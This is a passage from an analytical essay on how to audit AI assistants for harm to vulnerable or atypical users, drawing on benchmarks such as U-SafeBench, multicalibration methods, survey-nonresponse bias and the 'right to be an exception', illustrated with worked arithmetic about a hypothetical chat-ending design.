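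With five facts, the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, and the gap between judging with and without the profile shrank. When the researchers chose facts by relevance, a gap of 0.7 to 0.9 points remained for financial advice and 1.3 to 1.4 points for health advice. These figures seem to be absolute differences, because users with low vulnerability also had gaps of 0.7 to 0.8 points. The remaining gap in finance may therefore be little more than the usual disagreement between two ratings, while the larger gap in health is better evidence that something is still missing.

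How the researchers chose the facts made no significant difference, but the two lists were nearly the same, sharing on average 4.5 of the top five facts for health questions and 3.75 for finance. Both lists also depend on what people said they would do, and a teenager who wants to lose weight again might well not mention her anorexia.

An assistant also couldn't just ask everyone the same five questions, because the professionals largely agreed about what matters for managing debt (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all about drinking and other risky habits (0.15).

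A model may be given the crucial fact about a user and still not use it. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, a benchmark that states the user's medical condition or criminal record outright. It contains 1,507 requests that would be harmless from most people but risky from the person described, such as a pregnant woman's request that an assistant order beer. A model's safety score is the share of these requests that it refuses. Its helpfulness score is the share of 429 requests that it fulfils for users without the risk.

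The 18 models refused 18.6% of the risky requests on average and fulfilled 81.6% of the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best safety score, at 63.8%, while GPT-4o refused 31.9% and GPT-4o-mini only 7.4%. By comparison, GPT-4 had scored 99% on an earlier benchmark that didn't consider who was asking. The models did worst on risks to physical health, refusing 10.3%, and on tasks that required acting for the user instead of answering a question, refusing 9.9%.

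Then In and colleagues had 15 of the models list what to avoid with the particular user before responding. The average safety score rose from 21.3% to 28.0%, with a small loss of helpfulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 83.5%, and its responses became slightly more helpful. So at least one model had relevant knowledge that it didn't apply unprompted. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

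A model can score high on U-SafeBench and still serve unusual users badly. The benchmark counts only refusal as safe, so a model that answers with a careful warning fails. In one of its examples of a risky request, a person with depression wants to buy the ingredients for a margarita. The helpfulness score uses the same kinds of request but gives the user a general profile, such as a healthy man with no criminal record. A model could therefore get full marks on both scores by refusing every request from users with a listed condition and helping everyone else. To catch that, the benchmark would need to include harmless requests from people with depression.

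### Groups that nobody named

An auditor can report results separately only for groups that somebody has defined. Medical researchers call it hidden stratification when the data contain important kinds of case that nobody has labelled. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found that a model's performance on such cases could differ by up to 20%.

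Sometimes the company has all the features it needs but checks them one at a time. Suppose it checks option X separately for people who work nights and for people who moved home in the past year. The table shows how many feel better under X, with each group's share of all users in brackets.

| | Work nights | Work days | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved recently | 50% (4%) | 70% (16%) | 66% (20%) |
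| Have not moved recently | 70% (16%) | 65% (64%) | 66% (80%) |
| All | 66% (20%) | 66% (80%) | 66% (100%) |

Night workers do as well as day workers, and people who have just moved do as well as people who haven't. But among night workers who have just moved, half have nobody to call. Only 50% of them feel better under X, compared with 60% if the chat continues.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar pattern. A classifier that accepts all black men and all white women, and nobody else, accepts half of each gender and half of each race. It looks fair when checked by race or by gender alone, but it rejects every black woman. Kearns and colleagues found that standard machine learning methods can unintentionally produce milder versions of this on real data.

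The obvious remedy is to check the combinations as well. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, showed how to do this for predictions, with the technique they named multicalibration. The auditor first chooses the groups, such as every combination of up to four recorded features. The aim is that for every group and every predicted value v,

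|v − average outcome among members whose prediction is v| ≤ α,

where α is the error the auditor will tolerate. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any model's predictions.
2. Search for a group, and a predicted value within it, where the average outcome differs from the prediction by more than α.
3. Move the prediction for those people to their actual average.
4. Search again, and stop when there is nothing left to correct.

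Suppose the company's model predicts 66% for everyone under X, and α is 5 points. The search finds that the prediction is 16 points too high for night workers who have just moved, and lowers their prediction to 50%. Every other prediction is within 5 points, so the algorithm stops. The company still has to compare this 50% with the 60% who feel better when the chat continues, because an accurate prediction doesn't prevent a bad outcome.

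Each correction reduces the squared error, so the process has to end, as it does when Roth and colleagues reconcile two models. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that multicalibration costs almost nothing in overall accuracy, which removes one excuse for not doing it. It does take data. Their bound on the number of people needed grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

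where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Adding more groups is cheap, because only the logarithm of their number matters. But protecting groups as small as 1%, instead of 10%, multiplies the bound by about 32, and halving α multiplies it by about 45.

### False alarms and small groups

An auditor who searches enough groups will always find one that did unexpectedly well or badly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a group that did better than a model predicted, and ask how anyone could tell whether the model overlooked its potential or its members were just lucky. Like Hu, Kearns and colleagues point out that an auditor can always group together the people a model got wrong. Both papers therefore limit the search to groups the auditor can describe using recorded features.

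That still leaves room for chance findings. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 180 groups defined by two of them. Even if X had the same effect on everyone, testing each group at the usual 5% level would produce nine false alarms on average. The company could use half of its data to find suspicious groups and the other half to check them, which would cut the average to about 0.45. But it would also miss some real harm. In a test with 4,000 users, half of the data would contain about 80 night workers who have just moved, 40 under each design. The standard error of the difference between the designs would be 11 points for this group, so the check would usually miss a real loss of 10 points.

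Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, and point out that some allowance of this kind for small groups is statistically necessary. But this again understates the harm to the slow writers, whose 30-point loss would count as 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, the same as a one-point loss for 30% of users. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes that one measure of multicalibration error has this weakness, and also reports the error in the worst group after dividing by the group's size. That is fairer to small groups, but when there are many of them, the worst one will often have a high error partly by chance.

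Audits also face a computational obstacle. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a violation for some natural collections of groups. In practice, ordinary machine learning methods often find violations. In their system, one algorithm trains a classifier, a second searches for the group it treats worst, and the first then adjusts the classifier. They used this system successfully on crime data with 18 protected attributes.

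Companies have started using these methods. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of multicalibration used in hundreds of production models at Meta. According to the paper, earlier methods caught on slowly in industry partly because engineers had to specify the groups by hand, which is often difficult for them.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses MCGrad to correct language models that grade other models' answers. A judge may be miscalibrated when, for example, one answer is much longer than the other, and MCGrad searches for such cases automatically. In the paper's tests, it matched or beat every alternative. MCGrad could in principle improve the judge in Kempermann and colleagues' study, but it would need trustworthy human ratings to correct the judge against, which that study lacked.

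*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to predictions of when a model will make things up or give an unsafe answer. Its groups can be topics, so that the predictions are right on average for medical questions, for example. Because these are groups of questions rather than people, a predictor could be perfectly calibrated on questions about dieting and still be wrong about Aisha.

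None of this helps when the records lack the important feature. Researchers in medical imaging have tried to find unlabelled groups by looking for clusters in a model's internal representation of its images. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that these models learn during training to ignore differences that seem irrelevant to the task, so the representation may no longer contain the difference that defines the group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes another way to find hidden groups when labels are missing, and warns that the failures that matter in a clinic don't always match the labels developers have.

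An X-ray at least contains the difference. The company could look for clusters in what its users write, and it might notice people who mention having nobody to talk to. But if Helen writes only about her marriage, the data may not contain the difference at all.

### The people who stop answering

Every check so far assumes that the company hears from the people it harms. Suppose 60% of users normally answer the morning survey, but only 20% of those with nobody to call answer it after the assistant ends their chat. That group then makes up 3.6% of the answers under X instead of 10%. About 68.6% of respondents say they feel better, so X appears to gain 8.6 points when the true gain is 6.

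The error can grow after release. Suppose that X is now the standard design, and that every week a quarter of the remaining users with nobody to call give up on the app, while everyone else stays. If the company surveys its current users and they all reply, the share who feel better will rise from 66% to almost 70% in eight weeks. Nobody's mornings will have improved. The share will rise because the company has lost 9% of its users, all of them people X was bad for.

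To avoid this, the company should follow everyone who was in the test on the first night, whether or not they still use the app. Medical researchers do the same when they analyse patients according to the treatment they were randomly assigned, even if they stopped taking it. But some users may still not reply. If 5% of users under each design never do, the average effect could be anywhere in a range 10 points wide, depending on how those people felt, and that range is wider than the apparent benefit of X.

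The company can still learn from the response rates. In a test with 2,000 users per design, 56% would answer under X and 60% if the chat continued. That gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so chance would rarely produce it. It shows that X changes who answers, though not that X harms anyone, so the company shouldn't accept the survey results without checking them. It could then pick 100 of the users who didn't answer at random and try much harder to reach them.

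### One good answer at a time

Another kind of harm builds up over many conversations that each look fine, as with the user Anderson and colleagues describe who keeps asking for reassurance. A grader who scores one answer at a time would miss this harm, even with a full profile of the user.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots respond to vulnerable people over longer periods, using about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. A language model sorted each user message into one of five types, such as distress about an outside event, inner distress or a request for help, and each reply into one of seven types, such as advice, validation or a follow-up question. From these labels the researchers estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message. Their method also accounts for how conversations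 tend to continue, but overall its results are close to what simple counting would give.

When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to offer practical support, and 30 points more likely than Replika, which mostly asked questions. Some of this difference may come from how the conversations were collected, because Character.AI and Replika users chose to donate theirs, while the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study.

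In that study, 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to GPT-4.1, which could remember earlier sessions. Its chance of answering inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or 25 points from the first week to the last. For distress about outside events, the chance fell by 6.5 points a week. GPT-4.1 also became more likely to respond to inner distress by setting a boundary or referring the user elsewhere. Chu and colleagues warn that averages from the first week can hide disengagement by the fourth, and an audit that used only new conversations would have missed this change.

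It's less clear that the change was harmful, because the study didn't test whether people were worse off for getting fewer questions. A chatbot that remembers last week's conversation may need to ask less. The weekly figures are also averages over whoever took part that week. If all 110 people had completed four sessions, there would be 440 conversations, but the data contain 386, so a change in who took part could account for some of the trend. The researchers did check that the mix of user messages stayed about the same.

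Responses also seemed to vary with the user. People with more depression, anxiety and loneliness were 27 points less likely to get a follow-up question from GPT-4.1 when they described distress about an outside event. On Replika, they were 26 points more likely to get one when they expressed inner distress. Chu and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because some groups were small. If the differences hold up, an auditor who tests a chatbot with a cheerful invented user will learn little about how it responds to someone who is lonely.

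To find out whether repeated use harms people, a company has to follow the same people over time, but some tests that do this can still miss the harm. Suppose that each long chat makes a user's next morning 5 points better, but each week of nightly long chats makes all her later mornings 1 point worse, perhaps because she sees less of her friends. After five weeks the damage cancels the benefit, and after 20 weeks she is 15 points worse off than if she had never started. The company would miss this if it randomly chose each night whether to give her a design with long chats or one without. The damage would lower her mornings equally after both designs, so long chats would still look 5 points better.

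The company would have to assign each person to one design for months and compare how people's mornings change. More people will drop out of a long test than a short one. Because nobody would try both designs, the company would learn only about average effects.

### Choosing whatever raises the average

A company might release a harmful change by mistake. If it always releases whatever raises the average, it will also tend to pick certain harmful changes over better ones.

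Suppose the company also tests a milder version of X, in which the assistant suggests calling a friend but leaves the chat open. Users with someone to call gain 5 points and nobody loses anything, so the average rises by 4.5 points. X raises it by 6, so the company releases X. If everyone else gains 10 points, a change that takes 30 points from some users still raises the average as long as they make up fewer than a quarter of the total. The rule therefore filters out harm to large groups but can miss harm to small ones.

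These harms can add up. Suppose the company tests 20 updates a year, each on 1,000 users per arm, and releases any update whose test average is better than the current design's. Every update helps most users by half a point, but ten of them also leave 1% of users 30 points worse off, a different 1% each time. The company would release about 59% of the harmless updates and 54% of the harmful ones. After a year, the average would be up by about 4 points, but about 5% of users would be some 25 points worse off. Bigger tests would make this worse, because even the harmful updates raise the average by about 0.2 points. With unlimited data, the company would release all 20 and harm 10% of its users.

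An audit's other weaknesses can distort a developer's choice between versions in the same way. An update that only made unhappy users stop answering the survey would look like an improvement. A developer who picks the version that scores best with a context-blind judge has little reason to prefer one that asks Aisha about her health before giving her a diet.

The company could change the rule to reject any release that lowers a recorded group's score by more than 5 points. X would still pass until the company recorded which users have nobody to call, unless another recorded group happened to include enough of the people X harms. Once the company recorded that information, X would fail, and a version that asked before ending the chat could pass.

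## When should a system treat a user as an exception?

An assistant that asks before it ends the chat treats every user as a possible exception. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that people have a right to be considered as possible exceptions when a rule learned from data could do them serious harm. They want decision-makers to check whether the rule suits each person before applying it, whereas much of the work on fair algorithms compares how a rule treats different groups.

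### The presumption against the rule

On their account, a decision-maker shouldn't presume that a rule suits someone just because it is accurate on average. She must first take due care to rule out that this person is an exception, and how much care she owes him depends on how much harm the decision could do. If the harm is slight, a cursory check is enough. If it is severe, she should presume that he is an exception until she is confident that he isn't. She has to consider:

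1. Individualisation, meaning how much of the relevant information about the person the rule uses. A lending rule that uses age, address and occupation is more individualised than one that uses only age and address.
2. Uncertainty, meaning how unsure the prediction still is. Some uncertainty comes from missing information, and some from chance or from choices the person hasn't made yet, which no information available today could remove.
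3. Harm, meaning how bad the decision could be for this person. The greater the possible harm, the more individualised and certain the prediction has to be.

These considerations can conflict. A more individualised rule leaves fewer similar people to learn from, as the company found with its 12 users who were under 25 and lived alone. *Outliers Exist*, a related paper that describes the same framework as a duty on decision-makers, adds that no single consideration overrides the rest.

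The right concerns how a decision is made, not whether it is correct. A judge who denies bail never learns whether the defendant would have turned up in court, so the defendant can't prove that the judge made a mistake. But he may be able to show that the judge never considered whether the prediction suited him. The right is therefore useful for effects on wellbeing, where nobody ever sees both potential outcomes. Ana can't prove that option X caused her bad morning, but anyone can check whether the company asked about her circumstances before ending the chat.

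Human decision-makers overlook exceptions too, but Cen and Raghavan think rules learned from data deserve special attention partly because of their scale. If one employer misjudges a CV, the next may like it, but if every employer uses the same algorithm, they will all reject the same applicant. In the invented example, Helen would get the same bad advice every night she needed help.

### Why have rules at all?

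One objection to making exceptions is that rules exist to avoid judging case by case. A rule takes little effort to apply, treats similar cases the same way and leaves less room for favouritism. People who override good formulas also tend to do worse than the formulas. A company that has to consider whether each user is an exception might lose all the benefits of having a rule.

Cen and Raghavan accept that landlords may ban pets, even though the ban rests on a generalisation about pet owners, because generalisations are sometimes tolerable and even necessary. They also don't think someone can overturn a decision just by disliking it and claiming to be an exception. In an earlier draft, *The Right to be an Exception in Data-Driven Decision-Making* (2022), Cen adds that a decision-maker may consider the burden of individualising and its effect on others.

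Critics of fixed rules argue that they are a poor substitute for judgement when the harm is grave. American states adopted mandatory sentences partly to make punishment fairer and more consistent. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled in *Woodson v. North Carolina* that a death sentence must not follow automatically from the crime, and that courts must consider the offender's character and circumstances. Mandatory sentences also hadn't removed discretion, because some juries refused to convict and prosecutors could threaten heavier charges to get guilty pleas.

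Landlords also make exceptions when they screen tenants. Kiviat, Greene and Yoon studied how they do this, and Ari Waldman describes the findings in *How Algorithms Make Exceptions* (2026), a review for the online law journal Jotwell. Small landlords may phone an applicant to ask about a missed payment. Larger ones work with screening companies to decide in advance which blemishes to ignore, usually those with a familiar, sympathetic explanation, such as medical debt. But they made no exception for tenants who had been blameless in an eviction, because the same exception would have let in the worst tenants.

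Blei, writing about the study for *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, asks who is left out because their circumstances were too rare for executives to anticipate. Helen probably would be. The company's managers might think of exempting people who have just been bereaved, but not a married woman whose husband is in the next room. If users instead have to argue for an exception case by case, the process favours those who can explain themselves well at two in the morning. The company can avoid both problems by asking Helen only whether there is anyone she could call now, and not why.

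### What one question is worth

The right as described doesn't settle how much checking is enough. For option X, simple arithmetic helps. If the company asks "Is there anyone you could call now?", and everyone answers truthfully, it can limit X to those who say yes, which raises the share who feel better from 66% to 69%. So

value of asking = best result with the answer − best result without it = 69% − 66% = 3 points.

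The question is worth asking if it lowers users' chance of a good morning by less than 3 points on average. It might annoy people, or remind a lonely person of how alone she is. Suppose it lowers the chance by 10 points for users with nobody to call and doesn't bother anyone else. The average drop is then only 1 point. The users it upsets have a 50% chance of a good morning, which is worse than if the company had let them chat without asking, but much better than the 30% they would have had under X.

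The value of asking about a circumstance is the share of people in it multiplied by what each of them would otherwise lose. One percent of users write slowly and lose 30 points when the assistant closes a silent chat, so asking about slow writing is worth only 0.3 points per user. An assistant can't ask separately about each of a hundred rare circumstances, but it could ask one open question, such as whether there is any reason not to stop here tonight. That would let people like Helen mention something nobody had anticipated, though the answers would be harder to interpret.

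A system can sometimes recognise an exception from what the user has already told it. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) analyses real conversations from users in four countries of the Global South. The researchers rated the risk of each response twice, first by itself and then alongside health information the user had revealed in earlier conversations. With that information, about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk became high-risk, while only 6% to 10% of those that had seemed high-risk became low-risk. After adjusting for the first rating and the user's country, age and gender, the odds of a high-risk second rating were 3.5 times as high for conversations about emotional wellbeing as for general requests for health information. These are ratings, not observed harms, but they suggest that an assistant could find many exceptions this way. It would still have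 to ask about some things, since Kempermann and colleagues found that the facts people expect to volunteer only partly close the gap.

### When people wrongly claim to be exceptions

Some users who do have a friend will say that they have nobody. They may not want to wake anyone up, or they may just want to keep talking. Each of them misses a gain of 10 points. If a share f of users with someone to call answers this way, and the company honours every claim, then compared with using X for everyone

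gain from true claims = 0.1 × 30 = 3 points,

loss from false claims = 0.9 × f × 10 = 9f points.

The two are equal when f is one third, so honouring every claim beats ignoring every claim if fewer than a third of users with someone to call falsely say they have nobody. At one third, 1,000 users would make 100 true claims and 300 false ones. The company can accept that many false claims because a true exception loses three times as much under X as an ordinary user gains.

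If some users with nobody to call don't admit it, the company can tolerate fewer false claims. In general, the claim justifies an exception only if people with nobody to call are at least three times as likely to make it as people with somebody. Protests fail this test, because 90% of the first group and 60% of the second protested in the earlier example. A factual question might pass it, because someone with somebody to call who just wants to keep talking would have to lie.

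Meehl's broken-leg example raised the worry that people see exceptions too often. The company can measure how justified that worry is without finding out which claims are false. It can randomly assign users who say they have nobody to call to one of the two designs, then compare how often each group has a good morning. If exactly one in three users with someone to call falsely said they had nobody, X would have no average effect on the users making this claim. If only one in ten did, 19% of all users would make the claim, and X would lower their chance of a good morning by about 11 points. A test with about 315 of these users under each design would detect that loss four times out of five, and 3,300 distressed users would include enough of them for the test.

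But the test requires ending the chats of people who have just said they have nobody to call. The company would have done better to include the question in its original test, before it had any reason to think that X harmed those people. It would also need to repeat the measurement, because users who learn that answering "nobody" keeps the chat open may start giving that answer more often.

### When the harm is severe or permanent

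So far the loss has been 30 points, a moderate harm that lasts one morning. If an exception loses L points under X and anyone else gains 10, the assistant should keep the chat open whenever the chance that the user has nobody to call is above

10 / (10 + L).

The table shows how this threshold and the tolerable rate of false claims change with L, assuming that everyone who has nobody to call says so. A loss of 100 points is as bad as losing one good morning for certain.

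| Loss to a user with nobody to call | Keep the chat open if the chance she has nobody is above | Honouring every claim pays until this share of other users claims falsely |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 67% | 6% |
| 30 points | 25% | 33% |
| 90 points | 10% | 100% |
| 300 points | 3% | No limit |

At 90 points, X is no longer an improvement on average, and the company can no longer justify ignoring true claims because others are false. Above 90 points, the company should leave the chat open for everyone except users it has good reason to think have someone to call. Cen and Raghavan want this presumption for severe harm, and here it follows from arithmetic about averages.

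But the company might never notice that it had reached that point. In its survey, it only asks people whether they feel better the next morning, so a user whom X pushed into a month-long crisis counts the same as one who slept badly. Before looking at the results, someone has to estimate how severe a harm could be, because the welfare proxy may not measure it.

If a harm is permanent, neither the company nor the user can learn from the mistake, so it is worth gathering more evidence before acting. Cen quotes the philosopher Renée Jorgensen, who argues that we may harm someone only if "little if any new information" would change our minds, and that more harmful acts require firmer beliefs. Before asking a user, the company is 90% sure that the user has someone to call, but a single answer could overturn that belief.

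With a loss of 300 points, even the answer "yes" might not justify ending the chat. If one in twenty users with nobody to call says yes out of embarrassment, about 0.6% of those who say yes have nobody, and ending the chat is reasonable. If a third of the users with nobody say yes, the figure is 3.6%, just above the threshold. The assistant would then need to ask something harder to answer falsely, such as whom she would call, or wait until she had reached that person.

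The first row of the table shows the benefit of making mistakes easy to undo. If a user could reopen the chat with one tap and lost only 5 points, the company could tolerate far more uncertainty about her. But it should be stricter about accepting users' claims to be exceptions, because wrongly ending a chat would do less damage than wrongly continuing it.

### Suggesting, holding back and trying both

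The company could also replace X with the milder version described earlier, in which the assistant suggests calling a friend but leaves the chat open. This gives a 5-point benefit to users who have someone to call and harms nobody. The table compares this option with asking.

| Policy | Have someone to call | Have no one to call | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| X for everyone | 70% | 30% | 66% |
| Suggestion for everyone | 65% | 60% | 64.5% |
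| Ask, and everyone answers truthfully | 70% | 60% | 69% |
| Ask, but a third of those with someone say they have nobody | 67% | 60% | 66% |
| Ask, but half of those with nobody say they have someone | 70% | 45% | 67.5% |

Asking gives the better average result unless more than half of the users who have someone to call falsely say they don't. But suggesting a call protects people who are too ashamed to admit they have nobody, since they can ignore the suggestion without explaining why. It works less well for users who do whatever an assistant recommends.

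The company could combine the two by asking everyone and giving the suggestion to those who say they have nobody. A false claim would then do 5 points of harm instead of 10, and honouring every claim would do more good than harm as long as fewer than two in three users with someone to call falsely said they had nobody.

A system can also hold back when a user is unlike the people it learned from, which computer scientists call abstention. An assistant in the middle of a conversation can't literally abstain, because it has to either end the chat or continue, so it needs a safe fallback. If the fallback is the suggestion, it's worth withholding X from anyone whose chance of having nobody to call is above 5 / (5 + 30), or about 14%. This is lower than the 25% threshold for continuing the chat, because wrongly withholding X now does less harm.

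Abstention would help Farid, because the company could count the full-time carers in its data and find only 12. It wouldn't help Helen, whose record looks like thousands of others. Cen and Raghavan add that exceptions can arise because a model is too simple or was built for a different population.

A person can also be ordinary in general but unusual at a particular moment. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), which proposes a deferral-based method for models that interpret images, argues that risk depends on how a user's attributes interact with the setting. Someone with plenty of friends may have nobody to call while travelling abroad. A system that measured only how unusual she was in general would miss this.

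Abstention has a drawback for the people it is meant to protect. If the company always gives carers the suggestion because it knows little about them, it will never find out whether X would help them more. To avoid giving them a cautious second-best indefinitely, it would have to keep collecting evidence about carers, with their agreement.

Doctors sometimes deal with unusual patients by trying two treatments on the same person, several times each and in random order. Kyr, Svobodnik and colleagues (2021) review these single-person trials and related designs in *N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology*, and report that patients are more willing to join trials in which they can try all the treatments.

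These trials need a recurring decision, a fairly stable condition, and effects that appear quickly and then wear off. A sleep routine might qualify, but moving to another country wouldn't. Even a clear result may not hold for long, because the effect on the same person can change within months.

A long trial also uses up the time in which its result would be useful. Kyr and colleagues describe the same problem for rare diseases, where each patient in the trial is one fewer who can benefit from it later. They cite a rule that the best size for a simple trial is on the order of the square root of the number of patients it could eventually help, so a trial for a disease with 1,000 future patients should include a few dozen. If the rule also holds for one person's nights, a user who expects 100 distressed nights should spend about ten of them testing X.

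Ten nights, five under each design, are not many, and the company would learn more from one honest answer to one question. If the company tosses a coin to break ties, a user with nobody to call, whose true loss under X is 30 points, would have about a one in six chance of ending up with the wrong design. For a user who gains 10 points, the chance would be more than one in three. The first user would also lose one and a half good mornings on average during the trial.

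### Letting users correct what a system inferred

Asking works when someone knows what to ask, but users might notice other errors if they could see what a system had inferred about them. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that draws inferences from a person's ChatGPT history and links each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves, roughly 12 each, and discussed what should happen to the inferences.

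Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and most were more curious than upset. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Twenty-two inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. For example, one participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. It also treated another participant's single request as a habit, and she wanted to be able to reply, "chat, you're wrong". Another 15 inferences were accurate but still uncomfortable.

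The participants therefore wanted to correct or remove false inferences, but to restrict who could use some of the true ones. They also wanted inferences useful for only one task to expire afterwards. Expiry would suit facts that change, such as whether someone has anybody to call. Monteiro and colleagues recommend showing the evidence behind each inference, since participants used it to decide what to correct.

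The study is small, and its participants were American, mostly young and very familiar with AI. They rated what the researchers' tool had inferred, which may differ from what ChatGPT infers. The study also did not test whether corrections lead to better advice. In the pilot by Sun and colleagues, models kept guesses that users had contradicted, so deleting a stored inference may work better than correcting it in conversation. Reviewing inferences also takes effort, and Monteiro and colleagues leave open how to balance reviewing each one with setting general preferences.

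Letting users correct the system helps only when it has inferred something about them. If the company's assistant had recorded that Helen could talk to her husband, she could delete that. But if it ends her chat because it ends everyone's, there is no statement about her to correct.

People usually have to reveal more about themselves to be treated as exceptions. On a five-point scale, participants' average comfort with the AI company using an inference was 4.17 for their interests but 3.11 for their relationships. It was 2.09 for advertisers using inferences about relationships. Whether someone has anybody to call is the kind of fact they were most reluctant to share. The company could use the answer for one night and then delete it from the user's record, keeping only anonymous totals of how people who gave each answer felt the next morning. It could still measure the harm X does, but it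 would have to ask Helen the same painful question again.

### When users are least able to judge

The hardest cases are when distress impairs the user's judgement. A severely depressed person may say that she has nobody because she feels like a burden, even though her sister would gladly answer the phone. If the system honours her claim, she could lose much more than the 10 points an ordinary user misses. Cen and Raghavan advise decision-makers to be more cautious as the possible harm grows, but here either choice could do harm. If ending the chat with someone who has nobody does 300 points of harm, and failing to connect someone with her sister does 100, the threshold is 100 / (100 + 300), which is 25% again. Higher stakes change the threshold only if one harm grows proportionally more than the other.

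The assistant should still listen to people whose judgement is impaired. A depressed user may be wrong about whether her sister wants to hear from her but right that her sister is on a plane. The assistant can ask about each separately. It can also let her decide, while she is well, what it should do on a bad night, much as OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets users name someone beforehand. She should be able to change that decision, since she may later want to avoid the person she named.

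The company could also reduce the number of users who need to be treated as exceptions. If its system offered to connect users to a staffed helpline and stayed in the chat until someone answered, a user with no friends awake would still have someone to call.
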